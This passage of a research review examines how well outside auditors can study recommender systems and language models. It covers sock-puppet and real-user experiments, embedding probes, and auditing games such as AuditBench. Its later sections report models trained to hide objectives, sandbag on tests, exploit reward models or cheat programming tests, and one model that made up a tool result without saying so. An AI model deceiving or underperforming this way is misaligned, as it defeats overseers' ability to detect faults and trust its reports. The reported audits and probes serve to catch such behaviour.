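These findings describe the release, which may differ from what X runs. In January 2026 X published a separate, rewritten version of its recommender system, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse. They argue that publishing the production settings would resolve many of the dead-ends in tier II. They also want X to disclose Grok's prompts and the accuracy of each label. Auditors would also need the stored labels, because running a language model again on the same post may give a different answer. Their inventory is most useful as a list of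 specific things researchers and regulators can request.

### Experiments on real users

Twitter could measure the effect of its ranking without invented users because it had kept a randomly chosen group on a chronological feed for years. Nearly 2 million accounts in this group were active on a given day. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared the group with users who had personalised feeds. The Conversation gives totals of 11.6 million people in the chronological group and 46.5 million in the personalised group. The chronological total is presumably higher than the daily figure because far more people use an account at some point than on any one day.

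The study covered tweets from 3,634 elected politicians in seven countries. Ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven. It also favoured right-leaning news sources in the US, but the researchers found no evidence that it favoured the political extremes over the centre.

Random assignment of real users on this scale avoids two weaknesses of test accounts, because the users had real histories and chance differences between the groups were tiny. Using the previous section's sample-size formula and assumed variation between accounts, two groups of 2 million could reveal a difference of about 0.03 percentage points. The comparison between parties is less precise, because it also depends on the number of politicians, and a few popular ones can strongly affect a party's average.

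The experiment shows that ranking caused the difference in exposure, but not which part of the system was responsible or why. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's simulation suggests one possible explanation, that a rule favouring each user's own side can help whichever side has more users. Efstratiou and colleagues found another possible explanation in the 2023 feeds. To balance the sample, they matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 left-leaning ones. Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the ranked feeds of 179. Right-leaning accounts again gained from ranking, but the gain disappeared once the researchers controlled for attention from Musk, verification status and posting style, such as how agitating the posts were.

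That analysis used data from outside Twitter and came closer to explaining the skew than Twitter's own experiment did. But it found only a correlation, and Musk's ownership cannot explain a result that Twitter published before he bought the company.

Twitter also controlled who could check its experiment. The 2021 preprint lists Twitter employees and a paid consultant to the company among its authors. Twitter released aggregated figures but said it would be extremely difficult to share the raw data without compromising users' privacy. It said it was finalising a partnership to let outsiders reproduce such work with privacy-preserving technology.

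Meta allowed academics a larger role in a set of studies of the 2020 US election. In one, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes, including how polarised they were, did not change significantly.

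Test accounts could have measured some of the changes in the feed, but not changes in people's attitudes. The experiment's weakness is that the ranked feed used for comparison changed part-way through. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out in a letter to *Science* that Facebook had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election to limit false claims about voter fraud. They found that these changes reduced misinformation in the ordinary ranked feed. Readers could therefore have wrongly concluded that Facebook's usual ranking protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

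Random assignment is the study's best defence, because it still gives a fair comparison with the ranking Facebook used at the time. Guess and colleagues also warned in their paper that a different ranking system or a less polarised period might have given different results. Random assignment supports the result for late 2020, but Bagchi and colleagues are right that the result may not apply to Facebook's normal ranking. An experiment inside a company needs a log of every ranking change made during the experiment. Michael Wagner, an academic who was the Meta project's independent rapporteur, described the arrangement as "independence by permission".

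The finding on attitudes is also narrower than it may seem, because Guess and colleagues removed the algorithm for people who had already used it for years. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) describes a later experiment on X that tested the change in both directions, with nearly 5,000 US users over seven weeks in 2023. Turning the algorithm on moved users towards more conservative positions, while turning it off had no comparable effect. If Facebook's algorithm worked similarly, removing it for three months would not reveal an influence it had already had.

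### What recommenders learn about users

As the Netflix thumbnails suggested, a recommender can learn traits that don't appear in its code. Researchers have looked for politics and gender in embeddings, the points at which a model places users and items. The studies described here examined models that the researchers had trained themselves, reconstructions, or a company's model trained and analysed offline, and none examined a platform's live model.

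Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users*, tried to reconstruct part of X's model from its recommendations. A browser extension recorded more than 2.5 million "Who to follow" suggestions that X showed to 682 volunteers in France between January 2023 and May 2024. X's engineers had already published the general form of the scoring rule:

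score = (φₛ + φᵣ) · φₜ

Here φₛ is the position of the user who receives the suggestion, φₜ is the position of the suggested account, and φᵣ represents the type of link, such as a follow. In two dimensions, suppose φₛ is (1, 0) and φᵣ is (0, 0.5). An account at (2, 1) then scores 2.5 and one at (−1, 1) scores −0.5, so the system would suggest the first. The researchers worked backwards from the accounts X had suggested, adjusting everyone's position in 256 dimensions until those accounts scored high and others scored low.

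On suggestions held back from training, the reconstruction achieved an AUROC of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Three simple rules, such as suggesting the most-followed friends of friends, did worse than chance. The reconstruction therefore partly predicts X's suggestions but is far from an exact copy.

The researchers then looked for the direction in this space that best matched users' positions on a left-right scale, which other researchers had estimated for 8,249 of the users. The correlation was 0.887. It was also high for hostility to elites (0.863) and interest in news (0.848), and lower for age (0.562) and gender (0.384). With this many users, a search through 256 dimensions would typically find a correlation of only about 0.18 in pure noise.

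A more serious concern is that both sides of the comparison use the same kind of data. The left-right scores come from which politicians people follow, and the reconstruction used 4.4 million follow links alongside the suggestions. Some of the correlation may therefore come from the follow data the researchers put in rather than from what X's model had learned. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti answer that X also trains on follows, so if part of its data is enough to reveal political leaning, the full system can learn it too. That is a good argument that X's model can represent politics, but the correlation of 0.887 was still measured on the reconstruction rather than on X's model.

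They also tested whether the reconstructed model uses this information. For a direction w of length 1, they removed each user's position along it:

φ′ = φ − (φ · w)w

For example, if w is (1, 0), a user at (3, 2) moves to (0, 2). The researchers repeated the search and removal until no significant trace of left-right position remained, then generated new suggestions. The political diversity of the suggested accounts rose by about half a standard deviation, while their topics stayed almost the same. Removing left-right position changed the suggestions more than removing any other trait they tried.

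In *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?* (Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti, 2026), the researchers trained their own recommender because they could not get the platform's. This also avoided the overlap in data, because the model learned only from the websites that about 40,000 French Twitter users had linked to, while the users' political positions again came from the politicians they followed. The researchers gave the model no political information.

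The model placed users and websites in 12 dimensions. It developed one dimension that picked out right-leaning users and another that picked out left-leaning users, rather than a single scale from left to right. Right-wing and far-right sites scored high on the first, and left-wing media sites on the second. All the dimensions were at most weakly related to age or gender. Faverjon and colleagues thus show that a simple recommender can learn political leaning from ordinary sharing data alone. Their sample consisted of people who follow politicians, so the pattern might be weaker among less political users.

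Spotify's staff came closest to studying a platform's own model. In *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias in Latent Factor Recommendation*, Beattie, Lin and colleagues (2023) examined a production-level model that shortlists podcasts. They trained it offline twice, once with users' gender as an input and once without, and then used a linear probe to predict gender from the user embeddings. The probe was right 99 per cent of the time for the model trained with gender and about 82 per cent of the time for the one trained without it, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

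The study by Beattie and colleagues is the clearest evidence that deleting a sensitive field leaves the information in place, because listening habits also reveal it. An outsider could not easily have done this study, since it required users' recorded gender and the ability to retrain the model. But it did not measure how gender affected the final ranked lists. That would have required removing the gender direction and comparing the recommendations before and after, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did for politics.

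Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues at Amazon (2026) used sparse autoencoders instead of probes in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*. They began with 100,000 invented shoppers, each with a mixture of 75 known habits, such as "dog lover". The autoencoder recovered 73 of the 75 habits from the embeddings of a transformer trained on these shoppers' purchases.

They then studied the purchase records of about 5,000 real US consumers, using embeddings they built themselves. A language model labelled each feature based on users' purchases. To find new parents or people who had recently moved house, the system selected features with relevant labels and ranked users by them. On average, the top of the ranking contained 5.3 times as many people in the target group as a random selection would. The AUROC was only 0.715, so the method is much better at finding a likely group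 than at judging an individual.

An auditor could use such features to discover that a recommender represents pregnancy or religion, even if the auditor hadn't suspected it. Kozaczuk and colleagues point out that anyone who holds the embeddings and some users' histories could use the same method to infer sensitive traits. They add that a company could use the named features to find and remove sensitive information.

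Other researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to recommenders for different purposes. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) analyses a recommender that the researchers trained themselves. *The Future is Sparse* (2025) reports a live deployment at the recommendation company Recombee, where the autoencoder compresses embeddings to save memory and computing power. This shows that the technique can run in a commercial system, but nobody used it to audit what that system had learned about people.

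### Internal documents

Internal documents can show what a company knew about its model's effects and when it knew, which even a complete copy of the model could not. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave a large collection of internal documents to US authorities. In the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a "like"* (2021), Merrill and Oremus used them to reconstruct a dispute over Facebook's ranking weights.

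From 2017, Facebook's formula counted an emoji reaction, including the angry one, as worth five likes. A 2 per cent chance of an angry reaction therefore added as much to a post's score as a 10 per cent chance of a like. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic material or low-quality news. Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020.

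X's release leaves these values at 0.0. An auditor using a test account might have detected that Facebook promoted posts that made people angry, but could not have separated the weight from the many other signals in the ranking, or shown that staff had identified the problem about a year before the company removed the weight. The documents are evidence that Facebook knew about the problem and delayed fixing it, which matters when a regulator or court has to decide whether a company acted responsibly. They do not show that Facebook set out to spread misinformation.

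Court records have provided similar evidence about TikTok. In October 2024, Kentucky's attorney general sued the company and blacked out parts of the complaint that quoted confidential documents. The redactions were faulty, and Kentucky Public Radio and NPR published the hidden text. According to the complaint, TikTok had noticed that its main feed contained many people it considered unattractive, and changed the algorithm to show fewer of them. The documents also showed that, in TikTok's own test, a tool that prompts teenagers to limit their time on the app reduced average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The company did not revise the tool afterwards.

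An outside audit with enough real teenagers could have estimated the effect of the time-limit tool. It would have been much less likely to discover the ranking change, because an auditor would first have had to suspect it and then rate the appearance of people in thousands of videos. But the state's lawyers chose these passages to support their case, and TikTok said the quotations were misleading and the documents were outdated and taken out of context. Outsiders would need the full documents to judge that objection, and the dates and settings of the ranking change to test its effect.

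## How much access to internals improves audits of language models

As with the simulated Twitter timelines, researchers can check audits of language models against a known answer. In an experiment called an auditing game, they plant a behaviour in a model and ask auditors to find it. They can measure how much extra access helps by giving auditors different levels of access to the same model and comparing the results.

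### Games with human teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described a game that many later studies build on. They trained a language model to exploit the biases of a reward model, the software that scores its replies during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then looked for the hidden objective without knowing what it was. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). The team that failed could only send the model inputs and receive its outputs through an API. Goyal and colleagues note that the successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data.

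The result seems to favour deeper access, but the game combined white-box access to the weights with outside-the-box access to the training data, so their effects can't be separated. A team that can search the data may find text about the behaviour it is looking for. One failure among four teams could also be due to a lack of skill or bad luck.

A later experiment separated the model's internals from its training data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, had AI agents investigate the model from the 2025 game. Some of the agents could use a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into sentences. It consists of two language models. The first, V, writes a description of an activation h, and the second, R, tries to rebuild h from the description alone. Training minimises the error

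‖h − R(V(h))‖²

so the description has to carry information about the activation. Nothing in the formula requires every sentence to be true, and the descriptions do contain false details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, for instance, the tool might name a king whom the text never mentions.

Agents with this tool did better than agents without it, and some succeeded without seeing the training data. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* puts their success rate without the data at 12 per cent of runs, whereas agents that relied on conversation or a sparse autoencoder almost never succeeded. If runs are independent, 20 of them have a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer, but the auditor still has to recognise it among about 17 or 18 wrong ones. An auditor can therefore find a hidden objective from activations alone, but not reliably. The low rate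 hints that the human teams in 2025 owed much of their success to the training data.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set auditors a harder problem. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. The auditors received five models, two that underperformed on purpose and three benign decoys, so they could fail by suspecting a benign model as well as by missing a sandbagging one. The 2025 game on hidden objectives had no decoys.

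In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but could not train the models. They classified one model out of five correctly. They were more than 90 per cent confident that each of the three benign models was underperforming, and the only model they recommended for release was one that underperformed on most of the tests. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They classified two out of five correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

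The score understates what the internal methods found. Probes trained to detect deception gave consistently high scores to the model that underperformed most broadly, and Taylor and colleagues judge the probes significantly more effective than the black-box methods. But the probes also raised false alarms on a benign model, and the auditors could not establish that the probes were measuring deception. The auditors relied mostly on prompts and transcripts instead, which misled them.

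Training was even more useful. The auditors repeatedly trained the model under audit on a single correct answer that a stronger model had written to a test question. This exposed the broad underperformer. Later analysis showed that it would also have raised the other underperformer's score by 35 percentage points on the only test where that model held back, but the auditors ran out of time before trying it there. The same training raised a benign model's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, so a jump in score does not prove underperformance. Taylor and colleagues recommend this training to developers mainly for measuring a model's full ability, which does not require deciding whether the model was holding back.

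One team and ten models, five of them from an easier trial game, are too few to estimate how often any method works. In the trial, black-box methods caught one of the two underperforming models and led to no false accusations. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, also had more success with an easier target. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage its work but not to hide the sabotage, and flagged neither of two benign models. Deeper access adds less when a model doesn't hide its behaviour.

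### AuditBench: the same game, played thousands of times

People can play the same auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AuditBench uses an AI agent as the auditor, so that researchers can repeat the same investigation with different tools. Its 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

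Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained some models on transcripts of conversations that showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then gave each model either weaker or stronger training not to confess. These combinations produced the 56 models.

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the model under audit and write that model's standing instructions, and in most conditions it gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must list ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeds if any of them matches. Each model is audited 16 times with each tool, so each tool's success rate is calculated from 896 runs.

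Three of the black-box tools change how the investigator can query the model. Prefilling lets the investigator write the first words of the reply, which the model then continues. User-turn sampling has the model write the user's next message instead of a reply. Text completion has the model continue plain text outside any conversation. The investigator can write the prompts for these tools itself, or a helper model can generate a large, varied set and return all the results.

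| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Prefilling, user-turn sampling or text completion, used directly | 34.5–35.0 |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6 |
| User-turn sampling with a helper model | 53.2 |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0 |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9 |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3 |

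The investigator has the same access to the model with or without the helper. Using more and better prompts raised the success rate for text completion by over 20 percentage points, a larger gain than any white-box tool achieved. However, the black-box tools need more than the public chat window, so a company that offers outsiders only that window has not given them the access behind the 58 per cent figure, even though both kinds of access count as black-box.

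That figure also depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. On models trained on documents, text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs when the training against confession was weak and in 82.6 per cent when it was strong. The overall rate was 58.0 per cent, so the rate on models trained on transcripts must have been only about 31 per cent. Models trained on documents tend to reproduce them when asked to continue a text, so the tool works unusually well on that half of the models.

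Sheshadri and colleagues tested five white-box tools: two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the "logit lens" (which shows the words a model favours partway through its layers) and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). The tools helped only on document-trained models with weak concealment, where the average success rate rose from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to 46.9 per cent with a white-box tool. The rate stayed at about 34 per cent on transcript-trained models with weak concealment. With strong concealment, it fell by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on transcript-trained ones.

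Across all four groups these changes roughly cancel out, so the average white-box tool did no better than chat. Honesty steering lowers that average, and the other four tools average 38 or 39 per cent without it. The best two, activation oracles and steering based on prefilled confessions, each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The hardest models to audit were those trained on transcripts with strong concealment, on which no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

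AuditBench plants a behaviour in every model and measures only how often the investigator finds it. The investigator gets ten guesses, so nine can be wrong without penalty. A real auditor who made ten accusations against a company, only one of them correct, would not be considered successful. The decoys in the sandbagging game show how much harder the task becomes when a false accusation counts as an error.

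### Why auditors miss evidence they already have

Some tools produced the right evidence, but the investigator still failed. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and attribute it to three problems.

The investigator may not use a tool it has. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. In the document-trained models, text completion reliably exposed some behaviours when a helper wrote the prompts, but the investigator found those behaviours in only about 15 per cent of runs when it had to write the prompts itself. When it used prefilling, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have produced anyway.

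A tool can also distract the investigator from better ideas. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator investigated these false confessions. Petri, which starts from a fixed set of scenarios, many about high-stakes sabotage, had a similar effect. Investigators that read its summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as those with chat alone. Petri helped them identify a tendency to defer to users who were wrong, which they did in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. But they identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone.

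The remaining problem is that investigators can misinterpret the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the tests' expected answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a good clue, but the investigator followed up with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Investigators can misread black-box evidence too. Petri's summaries described one model as growing more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the investigator mistook this planted behaviour for flattery.

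When the investigator followed up the evidence, the same tool could make a large difference. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs. With the sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, because features about AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask the model about AI policy. With activation oracles, which did not require the investigator to piece together a topic from a list of features, it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 by prefilling with a helper model, which required no access to internals.

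Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, further reduced the need for interpretation by training models to describe their own hidden behaviours. They began with nearly 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have a known behaviour. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make any of these copies describe its behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach the same adapter to a new model derived from Llama and ask what is unusual about it. This requires access to the model's weights, which a chat interface does not provide.

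With the adapter, the AuditBench investigator succeeded in 59 per cent of runs, which Shenoy and colleagues compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool and 44 per cent for the best white-box tool. The revised version of *AuditBench* gives 58.0 per cent for its best black-box tool, so the adapter's lead may be only one percentage point. The result is still the best evidence that a method based on the weights can match good prompting in this game, though building the adapter takes hundreds of specially trained models.

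The adapter's results on older games are mixed. On a copy of the model from the 2025 game, it brought out 16 of 52 planted behaviours, compared with 2 when the researchers questioned the model without it. Its replies never stated the objective connecting those behaviours, to score highly with the reward model. On the two underperforming models from the sandbagging game, 33.0 per cent of replies reported some kind of deliberate underperformance, as did 15.8 per cent of replies from comparable models that were not underperforming. An auditor can use the difference between these rates as a warning sign, but a single such reply is weak evidence.

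### How far data and computing power can replace access

None of these games shows what a company could offer instead of access, such as permission to run more queries. Goyal and colleagues tested this by varying access, data and compute together. Access ranged from the final output, to its probability or raw score, to the hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. They measured data by the number of queries or transcripts, and compute by the size of the neural network the auditor used as a probe.

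The researchers trained probes for every combination of the three resources and measured how well each probe did. They drew curves through the combinations that gave equally good audits. If a curve runs from much access and little data to little access and much data, one resource can replace the other. If adding more of a resource never improves the audit, auditors have no reason to bargain for it. Each score is a minimum for what those resources allow, because somebody may design a better probe.

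The first task was to estimate a model's fairness gap, the difference between its average outputs for two groups, which can range from 0 to 1. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and let the probe see between 4 and 100 queries at a time. With reasonably large probes, more queries cut the average error of the estimates by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

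This is what we would expect from basic statistics. If an auditor compares the yes/no answers for 50 people in each group, the standard error of the estimated gap can be as high as 0.10, and seeing every activation behind those 100 answers does little to reduce it. With 400 answers, the maximum falls to 0.05. However, the experiment treats access and data as more separate than they are in practice. An auditor who has the weights can run as many queries as their computers allow, so access to the model also gives them more data.

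In the second task, a developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The probe had to tell honest answers from false ones on 1,500 small classifiers. It did no better than chance when it saw only the predictions (AUROC 0.50), regardless of its size or the number of queries. An auditor cannot tell which input produced a bare "yes" or "no", and would already have to know how the model behaves to spot a false answer.

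Greater access to the models improved the audits. On average, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 to the AUROC, and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added 0.05, probably because it preserves details of the input that later layers discard. Together, these gains raised the average AUROC to about 0.69, which is still far from dependable. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

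**Lies.** The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probe classified replies as lies or honest after training on up to 3,000 labelled transcripts. An AUROC of 0.90 here means that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest reply nine times out of ten.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
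|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as much data almost made up for the lack of access to a hidden layer. The 3,000 transcripts also need correct labels, and outside an experiment somebody would have to establish which replies were lies. Almost all the benefit of access came from the layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. For this task, a company could therefore give an auditor most of the benefit of internal access by sharing that layer's activations, without releasing the weights.

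The benefit of access differed between models. Using only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral. Full access raised the score by 0.08 for Gemma and by 0.21 for Mistral's model. Access to deeper layers also kept improving the probe on Mistral's model, though extra data could make up for missing layers there. A regulator who set an access requirement after testing only Gemma would probably set it too low for Mistral's model.

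All of these scores are for the kind of lie the probe was trained on, in which the model was instructed to deceive. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC was 0.99 on those lies and 0.67 on unfamiliar kinds. It fell to about chance (0.49 for Meta's Llama and 0.47 for Mistral's model) on lies in which the model gave a different answer than it did under neutral conditions. For that kind of lie, probes did best with only token probabilities and got worse with access to hidden layers. Extra training transcripts tended to lower the scores on unfamiliar lies slightly.

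The likely reason is that hidden layers contain a lot of information, and a probe can use parts of it that happen to correlate with one kind of lie. Token probabilities contain less information that a probe could use this way. An auditor usually does not know in advance how a model might lie, so 0.67 is probably a better guide to a real audit than 0.99. The lower figure also weakens the case for treating one hidden layer as enough, because that conclusion comes mainly from familiar lies.

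### Why the experiments point in different directions

Access to internals helped human teams find a hidden objective and was decisive in detecting falsified answers, but AuditBench's white-box tools mostly performed worse than good prompting. This is partly because the tasks differ in where the evidence lies. A fairness gap is a difference in outputs. Most of AuditBench's behaviours also appear in outputs when an auditor asks the right question, and some, such as flattery, appear in ordinary replies. But a yes/no answer to the wrong input shows no sign that the input was substituted.

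In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found that evidence can also be missing from the activations. They trained models to use a secret but deny knowing it. One model gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and a third gave advice that assumed the user was of a particular gender. A smaller language model then tried to guess each secret. When it asked directly, prefilling and user-turn sampling led it to the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time for the instruction and the gender, but much less often for the word.

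White-box tools also helped with those two secrets, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving its secret, in which case its activations may contain nothing for a tool to find. On ordinary requests, where the model had to use the secret, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders improved the guesses in most cases. The same tools generally did not help when applied to the original model, which had not been trained on the secret. This is good evidence that they were detecting the secret itself. An auditor with white-box access still has to choose inputs that make the model use its secret.

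An internal tool can also become unnecessary if the auditor is capable enough. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to infer the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay writer. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, Qwen did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. It had evidently picked up clues that it could not put into words. But Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, did much better than Qwen from the text alone. An auditor who has a strong model read the transcripts may gain much less from a small model's activations.

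Training an inspection tool for longer does not always make it more useful for audits. Bazzani and Mossing tracked several tests while they trained their autoencoders, and every score rose sharply during the first 100 rounds. After that, some scores continued to rise, but the tool became worse at revealing a book's period or the method behind an answer in mathematics, even as it got better at rebuilding the activation, which was what its training rewarded. Their explanation is that a detail can be valuable to an auditor but contribute very little to the rebuilding, so further training removes it from the description.

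The way researchers plant a behaviour can also favour one tool over another, as training on documents favoured text completion. For an early draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained the models for the word and the gender on small sets of examples about the secret and little else. This biased the activations so strongly towards the secret that white-box tools looked unrealistically good at finding the word. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training, and the advantage shrank.

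### From planted behaviours to natural ones

Most of the faults that developers worry about arise by accident during training on enormous amounts of data, and auditors have no list of known faults to check their findings against. *AuditBench* cites research showing that narrow training, the kind used to deliberately plant a behaviour, changes a small and readable part of a model's representations. A fault that emerged gradually could be more widely spread and harder to read.

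Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones, because the builders of these games train their models not to confess. Models with accidental faults usually have no such training. Taylor and colleagues point out that their models learned to underperform directly, without having to reason about it, so an auditor could not find evidence of planning in their written reasoning. A model that underperformed for reasons of its own might reveal this in its written reasoning, or it might adapt to the audit and be harder to catch.

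In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools for internal inspection on behaviours that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI investigator pick out unexpected replies. The investigator then edited the prompts and measured whether the behaviour changed. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a function that generated random numbers in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30, which showed that the original names had caused the error.

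The researchers used experiments like this to grade explanations. A second AI agent read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was no more than 15 points. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use activation oracles, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, all of which had helped auditors in earlier games.

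None of the three tools improved the predictions for either model studied. Karvonen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to make the predictions and got the same result with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a weak auditor does not explain the result. The evidence from the tools changed the agents' answers, but it misled them about as much as it helped. The outputs nearly always mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but those of the natural language autoencoder included a statement that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the claims in which it did.

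This is the most direct evidence that a tool's success in a game may not carry over to natural behaviour. But it covers only one kind of question. The agents already knew what the odd behaviour was and could read the whole conversation, whereas an auditor may need internal tools because nobody has noticed a problem yet. The agents could also read activations but not steer the model. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out steering because it would have let the agents come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. In a real audit, being able to run the experiment would be an advantage, and an auditor who can query the model can do so by editing the prompt.

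Bazzani and Mossing found the same weakness on a more artificial task. They gave Qwen multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and tested whether the autoencoder could distinguish wrong answers caused by the hint from those caused by ordinary confusion. None of their improvements to the autoencoder made it clearly better at this. Activations may hold little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt, and seem to hold more about what the model represents at the time. When a broken tool prevented Qwen from completing an office task and it made up the result, descriptions of its activations sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records", although Qwen did not disclose the fabrication in its reply.

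The introspection adapter also works less well outside the usual test setup. Shenoy and colleagues normally train the adapter on a clean model and then look for behaviours added later. For two behaviours, they instead started from a model that already had the fault, as an auditor of a finished commercial model might have to. The share of replies in which the adapter brought out the behaviour fell from 22 and 26 per cent to 8 and 10 per cent. Direct questions without the adapter had never brought it out. The researchers had still planted these faults, but an auditor who has no clean version of a model for comparison can expect rates closer to the lower ones.

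Internal tools have nevertheless helped to explain at least one naturally occurring fault in a major commercial model. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder suggested that the model had inferred, on thin evidence, that the user was not a native English speaker. In five conversations, each with a different language, the language appeared in the descriptions well before the model wrote in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language. The hypothesis came from the activations, but an outside auditor with access only to the model could not have confirmed it, because that required the training data.

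## When the system or the company behaves differently under test

Every behavioural audit depends on the system behaving the same way for the auditor as for ordinary users. This can fail if the company treats test accounts differently or changes the system once an audit appears, or if a language model detects the test and changes its behaviour without any action by the company.

### Platforms that change after an audit

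In July 2021, the Wall Street Journal published an investigation of TikTok that used sock-puppet accounts. One account, presented as a 24-year-old from Kentucky, played videos with tags such as "depression" or "sad" twice and all others once. After 224 videos, or 36 minutes, 93 per cent of the videos TikTok showed this account were about depression.

In *Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets*, Aarne (2022) tried to repeat the experiment that November and got a very different result. Over almost six hours of viewing, the new account was shown only two videos about depression, the first after about 700 others. Aarne also ran 13 experiments from Finland, in which some accounts simulated an interest, such as frisbee golf, school, politics or cooking, and others did not. The accounts with a simulated interest did not clearly get more videos about it than the rest.

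In December 2021, TikTok announced that it was making its recommendations more varied and testing ways to avoid showing many similar videos in a row. Its examples included sadness and extreme dieting, and the Journal had reported on depression and eating disorders. Aarne concludes that TikTok probably changed its system because of that reporting.

The timing and the topics make this plausible, but the experiment shows much less. In about 1,100 videos, the account modelled on the Journal's had only two chances to show its interest. The experiment therefore tested whether TikTok offers depression videos to a new user, but barely tested how TikTok responds to someone who watches them. The set-up also differed from most users'. Aarne did not have the US phone number TikTok asked for, and so ran the test without logging in, through a server in Atlanta and on the website instead of the app. Aarne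 could not copy the Journal's experiment exactly because the Journal had not published its full method.

The Finnish test had two other problems: the accounts watched for hours on end, and perhaps only a few dozen people were posting about Finnish politics. When Baumann and colleagues tested TikTok in 2024, matching videos made up more than half of the feed for each of their groups. Either the weak personalisation of late 2021 did not last, or Aarne's method produced part of it.

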